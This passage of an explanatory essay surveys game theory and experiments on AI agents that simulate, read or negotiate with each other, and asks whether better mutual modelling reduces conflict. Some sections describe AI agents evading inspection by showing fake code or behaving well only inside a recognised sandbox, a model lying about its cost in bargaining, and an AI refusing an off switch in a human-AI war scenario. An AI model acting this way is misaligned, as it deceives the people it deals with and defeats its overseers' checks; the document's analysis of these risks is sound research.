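At a cost of 101, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob picks the guessing game once in 200 times. (The paper prints 1/400, but its payoffs give 1/200.) Alice averages almost 99 and Bob about 75. Bob gets less because Alice steals the password when she simulates. With these payoffs, both gain only if the cost is between 100 and 180, so a falling cost would take them from no deal to a profitable one and then back to no deal.

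### When the simulator learns only the odds

An AI system might base its choice on a random source that nobody can predict, such as a quantum device. Running a copy of it many times would show how often it cooperates, but not what it will do next. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns only these probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who foresees a robot's exact move wins every time, but learning only that the robot picks each move a third of the time doesn't help.

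Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it \$100,000. If it cooperates, each side makes \$20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her money. Simulation costs \$2,000. If Alice could foresee the robot's exact move, the equilibrium would resemble the one with Bobble, and she would gain \$17,600 and Bob \$20,000. If she learns only the odds, cooperation unravels:

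1. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it.
2. He can keep lowering the rate. At 85%, Alice's average gain from trusting the robot only just covers the \$2,000.
3. Bob can go lower still. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she can't get the money back, so she will trust any robot on which she expects to break even. That takes a rate of only $100/120$, or about 83%.
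4. At 83%, Alice gains nothing by trusting and never recovers the cost of simulation, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to cooperate at all, and she walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation of this kind never creates an equilibrium that both players prefer if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. A robot that decides what to do after Alice has handed over her money is such a player. They assume that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

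Cooperation returns if Alice can partially trust the robot. For example, she might register the business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability $p$, Alice prefers full trust to partial trust when

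$$20p - 100(1-p) \;\geq\; 10p - 25(1-p), \quad\text{i.e.}\quad p \geq \frac{75}{85} \approx 88\%.$$

Bob now has a reason to stop at 88%. Just above that rate, Alice trusts the robot fully when she simulates, and Bob averages \$29,400. Just below it, she switches to partial trust and he averages about \$11,800. At 88%, Alice profits by an average of \$5,900, which is enough to pay for a simulation.

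In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She averages \$3,400 and Bob \$17,200. Both do better than if she walked out, but the robot still takes her money in about 16% of encounters, compared with 0.4% in the plain trust game with exact prediction.

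Unpredictable randomness can also help by protecting secrets. Someone who knows only the odds of each password being chosen can't work out which one was. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which learning the odds of the other player's choices leads to an outcome that both players prefer, while predicting those choices exactly doesn't.

Designers may find it hard to check in advance whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether learning the odds creates an equilibrium better than all the existing ones. This is true whether "better" refers to one player, both players or their total payoff. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Small games like the ones above are still easy to solve, but the theorem makes it unlikely that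 any simple rule separates the games that simulation improves from those it doesn't. This is why the positive results cover only particular classes, such as games with partial trust.

The effects of exact prediction are also hard to assess in the worst case, but often easier in practice. Kovařík and colleagues show that if a game's payoffs have no ties or other special relationships and the cost of simulation is low, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the number of combinations of actions. They recommend checking whether simulation would help before introducing it or changing its cost.

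### When both sides can read the code

In these simulation games, only one player can simulate the other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs where no player could do better by changing only its own program.

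The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. In his example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so both get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

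Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes programs that look instead for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler repair, in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it until one of the nested copies cooperates outright, which takes about 100 levels on average when $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Every copy further up then cooperates too. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets only $5\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1.04$ on average, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

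Reading code also makes many other outcomes possible. Any achievable combination of payoffs can be a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. (Such results are called *folk theorems*.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure 1, so in one equilibrium player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. The programs follow a shared coin toss. On heads, both cooperate, and on tails, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. If player 2 submits a program that doesn't follow this plan, player 1's program defects, which leaves player 2 with at most 1. Player 2 therefore does better by accepting the plan.

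The bad outcome also remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes this point with *constant programs*, which ignore the other program's code and always take the same action. If two actions form an equilibrium of the original game, the matching constant programs form a program equilibrium. For example, if the other player has submitted "always defect", no program does better against it than "always defect", even one that can read the other player's code perfectly.

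Letting programs read each other's code doesn't ensure a good outcome, because the people choosing the programs still have to guess what the other will submit. Suppose each driver in Chicken submits a program that swerves if the other program is identical and keeps going otherwise. If the two programs match, each driver gets 3. If the drivers have written slightly different versions, both programs keep going and the drivers crash, even though each program read the other's code perfectly and both drivers wanted to swerve. This isn't an equilibrium, since either driver would do better by submitting the other's version, but they would learn that only after the crash.

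One-sided prediction is sometimes better at ruling out bad outcomes. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each may hunt a hare alone if they expect the other to do the same. Kovařík and colleagues note that subsidised simulation removes this bad equilibrium, because a hunter who knows that the other will simulate them and respond can hunt the stag.

Recent work uses language models as the players or as readers of code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses them as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's program, because the original form of program equilibrium is very hard to use in practice. An approximate interpreter could ignore the extra space that makes Tennenholtz's program fail. But it could also misread a hostile program as friendly, and then a deviating program would no longer be guaranteed to get at most 1.

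### Telling a rival only what it can't exploit

The program games above assume that all players know each other's payoffs, which leaves out the private information that Fearon blamed for some wars. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let players reveal private information only to counterparts whose programs commit them not to exploit it.

In one example, two countries dispute territory, and only country 2 knows whether it is strong or weak. It could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack that site. Country 1 wouldn't attack without this information, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

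Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is strong with probability 0.2. It wins a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. As in the earlier bargaining example, country 1 can make a safe offer of 0.6, which leaves it with 0.4, or a risky offer of 0.2, which gives it 0.68 on average. It makes the risky offer, which a strong country 2 rejects, so 20% of disputes end in war.

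A strong country 2 could let in inspectors and get an offer of 0.6, which is no more than it expects from a war. If an attack on the weak point would reduce its payoff by 0.15, letting the inspectors in leaves it with 0.45. So it keeps them out and fights, although it could have proved its strength.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 reveals everything to country 1 only if country 1's program rules out attacking the weak point and makes an agreed offer.

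| | Strong country 2 gets | Weak country 2 gets | Country 1 gets on average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, or inspectors only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 20% |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0 |

The agreed offer here is 0.65 if country 2 is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Neither country does worse than before, and the 0.2 that each war would have destroyed now goes to them.

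DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with devices that each choose two things after examining the other players' devices, namely whom to tell and how to act. If every device is the expected one, they all disclose and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others tell it nothing and punish it. Their theorem covers any achievable combination of payoffs that is good enough for each player to prefer it to being punished. If $t_j$ is player $j$'s private information and $x_j(t_j)$ is what the plan gives it on average, there must be a punishment $\tau$ by the others such that

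$$x_j(t_j) \;\geq\; \max_{a_j}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t, a_j, \tau)\mid t_j\big] \quad \text{for every } t_j.$$

The right-hand side is the most that player $j$ could get while the others punish it, without knowing their private information. Any combination that meets this condition is an equilibrium of the game with devices, and there are no other equilibrium payoffs. The theorem also relies on several assumptions:

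- A player can disclose the truth or nothing, and can't pass off false information as true.
- Players can bind themselves to act and disclose according to what the other devices would do.
- They start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of private information is.
- They can all see a shared random signal, like the coin toss in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Outcomes with no waste are possible here largely because of the assumption that nobody can disclose a falsehood. The mediator described earlier had to let some talks fail so that weak rivals would stay honest, which isn't necessary when players can't lie.

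The devices, like other programs, make more outcomes possible but don't determine which one occurs. In the example, a strong country 2 could get anything from 0.6 to 0.8 without either side preferring war. If one country's program accepts only 0.62 and the other's accepts only 0.78, they may still fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem and say that when several plans are efficient and arguably fair, players would need to coordinate on one or be flexible about which they accept.

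They also show how to build the devices as computer programs by extending Oesterheld's idea. A program checks whether the others disclose to it and cooperate with it, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it goes ahead without the full set of checks, so that the nested simulations come to an end. The shared signal makes the programs do this together. It also hides from each program how deep in the nesting it is, because a program that knew it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real encounter. This leaves some room for exploitation. If $\bar{u}$ is the highest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most

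$$\bar{u}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

by submitting a different program. That is about 2% of $\bar{u}$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and 23% when it is 10%.

### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All these results assume that the agent a player inspects is the one it will face. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also list this as an obstacle and do not claim to have solved it.

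In the trust game, suppose Bobble can show Alice an honest AI but run a dishonest one, and Alice's inspection catches the switch with probability $k$. Even if she inspects every time, faking earns Bobble an average of $150(1-k)$, compared with 25 for running an honest AI, so faking is more profitable unless $k$ is above 5/6. Below that, for example at 80%, Bobble never does worse by faking, whatever Alice does. It therefore fakes and she walks out, so the inspection is no better than none.

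A digital signature on the code identifies who approved a file, but not which file is running on the other side's machines. Even a genuine copy of the running code reveals nothing about other systems that the same owner may be running. To get around this, both sides could run their agents on hardware controlled by a third party they trust, but conditional disclosure was supposed to make such a party unnecessary.

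Showing code can also reveal the private information that the disclosure rules were meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code that governs strategy from the code that holds secrets. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a sealed environment where the copies read each other in full. The copies would be allowed to report only what each side's device had agreed to do and disclose, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Both sides would still have to trust the environment and know that the agents outside it matched the copies inside.

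An agent that can read another's code may still not understand it. In a neural network, a commitment might be spread across billions of numbers instead of written in a readable line of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. They say their theorem requires more transparency and commitment than current AI systems and human institutions can achieve.

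Running a copy of an AI doesn't require understanding its code, but it works only if the copy behaves as the original would. Kovařík and colleagues expect accurate simulation to get harder as AI agents become more capable, because a capable agent may be able to tell a simulation from a real encounter. If Bobble can recognise Alice's sandbox, Bobble can cooperate there and rob her afterwards, which works as well as showing her fake code.

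## What experiments with language-model agents show

The formal models assume that players respond as well as possible to whatever they learn. Language models now bargain, bid and play simple games against each other, so researchers can see what they do with information about an opponent.

An experiment can change what an agent knows about its opponent, how well it reasons about the opponent, or whether the opponent is aware of either. According to the theory, being better informed hurts a player mainly when the opponent is aware of it, as in the reliance game. If an agent does worse because of information that its opponent doesn't know it has, the agent has probably made a mistake. Secret information can still hurt the other side or start a fight, as the signal about a bargainer's toughness did.

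### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, model and warranty, and each agent had its own randomly drawn preferences. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The published prompts don't tell an agent that the other side has such a list. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The agents' scores run from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

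| Who knows the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal | Combined score, counting no deal as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.99 |

(The two scores appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The last column adds them and multiplies by the share of negotiations that did.)

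When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain is solid, and a repeat with DeepSeek-R1 found almost the same gain. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The rise in failed negotiations is also doubtful. In a second batch of 100 negotiations where neither side had a list, only 5% failed, and with DeepSeek-R1, giving the seller the list changed the failure rate from 11% to 10%.

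The informed agents did understand their opponents. In their written reasoning, they often named the other side's priorities early on. But the sellers used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without getting much in return. This may be partly because both agents' instructions included "Making a deal is important!" Cosentino and colleagues also had agents write down a concession and a matching demand before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and the failure rate among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%.

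In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap between belief and action in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The beliefs about hidden facts that they decoded from the models' internal states were more accurate than those the models stated in words. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. The sellers' generosity may therefore disappear as models get better at acting on their beliefs.

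### Exact values and harder bargaining

Newer models already exploit such information more. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly playing against copies of themselves. In one game, two agents could swap units of two goods. Depending on the condition, they knew either which good the other preferred or exactly how much the other valued each good. Each model played 90 markets per condition, and the table shows the share of the maximum total gain that four of the models achieved.

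| Model | Knows the other's ranking | Knows the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

With exact values, the two models already close to the maximum did worse, and the two far from it did better. An agent that knows the exact values can more easily find a good trade, but it can also see how far it can push the other side. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain while lowering the total. In markets where the second agent had more scope for such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent gained 11.1% of the greatest possible total, and the first lost 22.5%.

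Good trades are harder to find when there are more goods. With ten goods, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1 went from 63.8% to 80.4%. Exact values also helped when a third copy of the model acted as a mediator, proposing a trade that both agents could accept or refuse. A mediator that knew the exact values came close to the maximum, whereas agents negotiating directly on the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. However, the mediator was told to maximise the total, so it differed from the agents in its goal as well as its role.

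In a second game, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of one item. Any agreement produced the same total gain, so they lost value only if they failed to agree. Agents learned either that some profitable price existed or the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value, with 30 negotiations per condition. With a limit of four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%. With a limit of six, it raised Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100%.

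The agreements became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues score an equal split as 1 and a completely one-sided one as 0. GPT-5.1's average score among agreements fell from 0.84, the score of a 70–30 split, to 0.24, the score of a 94–6 split. Grok 4.7's fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

One conversation shows how a bluff can destroy a deal when the exact figures are hidden. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6. The buyer raised its offer to 26, the seller refused, and both got nothing. This is the problem Fearon described. Exact information would have exposed the lie. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, exact information improved the results of all six pairings in markets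 with little to divide, on a measure that counts breakdowns as zero.

They also tried giving the exact figures to only one side, without telling the other. In the shortest version, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. When sellers named the price, having the exact figures raised their gains for all ten models, compared with both sides knowing only that a deal was possible. When buyers named it, the informed sellers' gains stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. In theory, the figures have no value to a seller that can only accept or refuse, because it needs to know only its own cost. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the figures, because the uninformed side also lost the assurance that a deal was possible.

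### When everyone knows who knows

Erdogan and colleagues' third game was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers simultaneously submitted one price each. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least the asking price. All agents knew either how the buyers and sellers ranked or everyone's exact values and costs, and they learned from the prompt that everyone could see this information.

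With exact values, nine of the ten models achieved a smaller share of the possible gain across 30 markets. GPT-5.1's share fell from 98.9% to 91.0%, Claude Opus 5.5's from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but their prices were too far apart.

Suppose a seller has a cost of 20 and a buyer values the item at 80. Any price between 20 and 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, because neither can do better by changing only its own price. A seller who knows that the buyer could pay 80 may ask for 70, while a buyer who knows that the seller could accept 20 may offer 30. If they do, they don't trade, and a gain of 60 is lost. The results fit this explanation. When they knew the exact values, sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash offered less.

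These auctions come closest to showing that better mutual knowledge makes agents waste more. The loss may depend on agents having only one chance to name a price, since the same models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, agreed more often with exact information when they could exchange messages in the bargaining game. But the auctions also had several buyers and sellers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking.

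Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which only the buyers or only the sellers saw exact values, and everyone knew which side it was. They used four models and 15 markets. The informed side got a larger share of the gains with every model, so being openly informed did not visibly hurt that side, though a larger share of a smaller total can still be a loss. They did not test auctions in which one side had the same information secretly.

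Games in which agents read each other's code are also open in this sense, because each side knows that the other can read its program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote programs for such games and responded to each other's programs over repeated play. Some strategies were cooperative and others simply maximised their own payoff. Deceptive strategies also appeared, even though opponents could read the code.

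### Reasoning harder about the opponent

Other experiments try to improve agents' reasoning without changing the information they have. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to split \$10 and a responder accepts or refuses. In this version, a refusal led to another round, and both agents got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and varied whether it reasoned about its own aims, the other agent's, both or neither. The ability to reason about others' beliefs and aims is called *theory of mind*. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games in total.

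Yadav and colleagues report that theory-of-mind prompts brought behaviour closer to human norms, but that most effects of the reasoning method disappear in a statistical check that allows for similarities between games. They measured closeness to those norms rather than conflict, and counted a greedy proposer as closer to the norm if it demanded at least 70%. There was also little conflict to prevent, since even two greedy agents reached a deal in 93.7% of games.

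*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents coordinate worse, even on shared tasks, when they reason about each other to different depths. For example, when two robots meet in a corridor, one can step around the other if it predicts that the other will keep to its usual side. But if both make that prediction, both step aside and they still block each other. To address this, Mu and colleagues propose an agent that estimates its partner's depth of reasoning from past behaviour and uses that estimate to predict the partner's next move.

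Better reasoning can also reduce cooperation without improving predictions of other players. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games. In a typical version, each of four players has 20 tokens, and each token contributed gives every player 0.4 tokens, including the contributor. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 32. A player who keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything gets 44, and if nobody contributes, each has 20. A player ends up with more by keeping its tokens whatever the others do, so it can work this out without modelling anyone. The result is therefore a reason for caution about reasoning in general, but weak evidence about the effects of modelling others more accurately.

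Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models adjust the depth of their reasoning as a game goes on. He ran this public-goods game for ten rounds with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 360 combinations of settings. People usually contribute less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models also contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not contribute less in an announced last round. Teo concludes that they retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for a familiar type of game instead of reasoning through the specific game.

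This may not hold for other models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large moved towards defection near the end of repeated games. Teo himself cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models stop cooperating in the last round.

Teo also used a guessing game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should guess 33. One who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22, and a third step of reasoning gives 15. People average about 37, and Teo cites a study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18, between the second and third steps. In the worked example of Morris and Shin's model, a poor public signal helped groups who reasoned two steps deep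 and hurt those who reasoned three steps deep. If models reasoned to the same depth in that game, they would be near the point where the signal starts to do harm, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Information better left unused

An agent that can't refuse information might still protect itself by not acting on it. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tests this with the party game The Chameleon. All players but one know a secret word and give clues to show each other that they know it. The remaining player, the chameleon, tries to blend in and can still win by guessing the word. In four-player games with 16 possible words, GPT-5 players who knew the word never beat a GPT-5 chameleon, though they would have won 23% of the time by ignoring the word.

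Their clues gave too much away, much as the informed participants in Jacquemet and Koessler's experiment revealed the state by acting on what they knew. This is a failure to hide information. It doesn't test whether a model would decline to receive information, and none of the experiments described here offered agents that choice.

### What the experiments leave out

These agents' goals come from their instructions, and small changes in wording can alter their behaviour. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which should make no difference to a player who only wants a higher payoff. The scaling changed how much the models cooperated, and so did switching between English and Vietnamese. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models told that a game was not zero-sum tried to maximise the total payoff instead of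 playing the equilibrium. Such changes might have less effect on an agent with a lasting goal of its own.

Erdogan and colleagues' agents mostly faced copies of themselves, but their prompts didn't mention this. The agents might have bargained less hard if they had known, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. Erdogan and colleagues used recent models but set them to low reasoning effort, and most of the other experiments used older or smaller models.

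Failing to reach a deal also does little harm, because the agent keeps what it had. This was true even in Project Deal, a trial described by Erdogan and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude agents traded real goods for about 70 people and closed 186 deals. Some studies simulate attacks, but these destroy nothing real either. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the models' private reasoning was split between striking first as a precaution and trying to establish peace, and public messages helped keep the peace. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts models in simulated nuclear crises and asks them to forecast the opponent's next move and judge how well the opponent predicts theirs. That judgement is close to the quantity that matters in the theory, but an experiment would have to control it to measure its effect.

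### An experiment that would separate the three

The main experiments differ in what they changed and in what the other side knew about it.

| Experiment | What changed | Did the other side know? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosentino and colleagues, car sale | Knowledge of preferences | Not told |
| Erdogan and colleagues, swaps and bargaining | Knowledge of values | Not told |
| Erdogan and colleagues, auctions | Knowledge of values | Always told |
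| Yadav and colleagues, ultimatum game | Method of reasoning | Not told |
| Mu and colleagues, shared tasks | Depth of reasoning | Estimated from past play |

None of these experiments keeps an agent's information and skill the same while changing only what the other side knows about them. A compound game like Neyman's could do this without lying to either agent. Two agents would play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both swerve, 1 each if they crash, and if only one keeps going, 4 for that driver and 2 for the other). Driver 2 would choose first. Driver 1 would see that choice with probability $p$ and otherwise choose without seeing it. Driver 2 would know $p$ but not whether driver 1 could see. The theory predicts that driver 2 always keeps going when $p$ is above 1/3. Below 1/3, both drivers are assumed to randomise.

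| Chance that driver 1 can see | Driver 1 gets if it sees | Driver 1 gets if it doesn't | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 3 | 2.5 | 27.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.5 | 32.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The difference between the two payoffs in a row is the value of seeing the move. Comparing payoffs across rows, with the driver's view held fixed, shows the effect of what driver 2 believes. Repeating the game with stronger and weaker models, or with more and less time to reason, would measure the effect of skill.

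The experiment would also test whether a small chance of being predicted causes more crashes and a large chance prevents them. Detecting a rise in the crash rate from 25% to 32.5% would take roughly 570 independent games per condition, but most of these studies had 100 or fewer.

The same game could test whether agents decline harmful information. Before driver 2 chooses, driver 1 could publicly give up its chance to see. This should raise driver 1's expected payoff from 2 to 2.5 at 90%, but lower it from 2.65 to 2.5 at 30%. An agent that understood the danger would give up that chance in the first case and keep it in the second.

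To penalize crashes, the experimenters could take away computing time that the agents need for a later task. They should also ask driver 2 what it expects driver 1 to do after driver 1 sees driver 2's choice. Otherwise, if the announced odds made no difference, they could not tell whether the theory was wrong or driver 2 had misunderstood the game.

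## The argument that better mutual modelling means less fighting

Experiments on today's models can't settle the behaviour of much more capable systems, so the argument that they would fight less rests mostly on theory. It comes up often in online discussions of AI safety, and its strongest version builds on Fearon. If two rivals agreed on how a fight would end, they could avoid it, divide the prize in the proportions the fight would have produced, and share whatever it would have destroyed. Rational rivals fail to do this mainly because they hide information from each other or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

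Capable software might overcome both obstacles. Suppose one system claims to have a secret weapon that would lose its value once revealed. Its rival could commit to offering more if a procedure they both trust confirms the claim. If they still disagreed about who would win a war, they could simulate it and commit to accepting the result. They could also build a joint successor that pursues both sets of goals, weighted by each side's bargaining power.

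The argument needs five premises:

1. Such systems would fight mainly because they are uncertain about each other.
2. Better modelling removes that uncertainty.
3. Each gain in accuracy helps, including gains that fall short of certainty.
4. Both sides improve together, and each knows it.
5. Knowing more does not undo the commitments, insurance or privacy that kept the peace.

### Other reasons to fight

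Uncertainty about a rival is one of at least four causes of costly conflict, and disclosure does not cure them all.

| Cause | Example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A strong rival can't prove its strength and gets too low an offer | Yes, if the proof is reliable and the other side can't exploit it |
| Inability to keep a deal | A declining power attacks before its rival grows stronger | Not by itself, but binding promises would |
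| Incompatible commitments | Two systems have each bound themselves to demand 60% | Only if one of them looks before committing |
| A preference for conflict | A system values its rival's losses | No |

A mild preference for conflict narrows the bargaining range without closing it. In Fearon's \$100 dispute, each side accepts any share above \$30. If each side also counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents to itself, each needs at least about \$43, so they can still settle. The range disappears only when each cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain.

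Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to humanity and AI systems of roughly equal power with conflicting goals. He expects uncertainty to be a serious problem, but he also describes two problems that remain when both sides are fully informed. First, AI systems may grow stronger quickly and in jumps, so neither side can expect today's bargain to last. Second, some of the obvious bargains would shift power, since an AI system would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself.

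The other problem Goldstein raises is a lack of shared limits once a war has begun. Human enemies often restrain themselves at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians for the other side to spare in return. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Accurate prediction would help, because a side that knew its choice would be foreseen could safely hold back, since the other would then do better by holding back too.

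Language models have also failed at problems where uncertainty is not the main difficulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. The best of the 15 models tested, all now old, kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Each agent can gain in the short run by taking more, however well it predicts the others.

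Binding promises would seem to solve the problem of shifting power, since a rising system could promise not to exploit its future strength. But this doesn't support the argument, because commitment would be preventing the fight rather than better modelling. Two systems that foresaw each other's growth perfectly but couldn't bind themselves might fight because of what they foresaw, like the declining power in Fearon's model. The first premise is most plausible for systems whose relative power is stable, and least plausible for humans facing AI systems that are improving fast.

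### Secrets worth keeping

Better modelling doesn't have to be perfect to prevent fights that come from honest disagreement. Suppose a fight would destroy a fraction $d$ of the prize, A puts its own chance of winning at $p_A$, and B puts A's chance at $p_B$. Each side wants at least what it expects from a fight. No division can satisfy both if

$$p_A - p_B > \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

If a fight destroys 20% of the prize, the two sides will fight only if their estimates of either side's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, no disagreement is large enough to make them fight.

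Goldstein thinks large disagreements between humans and AI systems are likely, because benchmark scores are weak evidence of who would win a war, the two sides have never fought one, and people have little insight into how AI systems plan. He accepts that both sides might be unsure in the same way, and so not disagree. But they may analyse evidence very differently, people may be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI as a tool, and bluffs work better when nobody can measure strength. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and building AI systems that analyse information more like humans do, so on this point he agrees with the argument.

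Information that one side wants to hide is a harder case. Hammond and colleagues treat differences in what agents know as a risk factor for conflict. Like Fearon, they argue that bargains fail because of the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, and conclude that general progress in AI may not solve the problem.

A rival's abilities may also grow as fast as the ability to model it. As a system improves, it becomes better able to beat a person at Go, but no better able to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Predicting a rival that is also improving and would rather not be predictable may be more like playing the copy.

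The best reply is that a side can reveal how strong it is by declining to prove it. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20%, 50% or 80%, and B can prove its strength without losing anything. If no type of B offers proof, A assumes that each has a 50% chance. The strongest type then does better by proving its strength. The remaining types average 35%, so the middle type offers proof too. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer that a silent B is weak. Economists call this *unravelling*.

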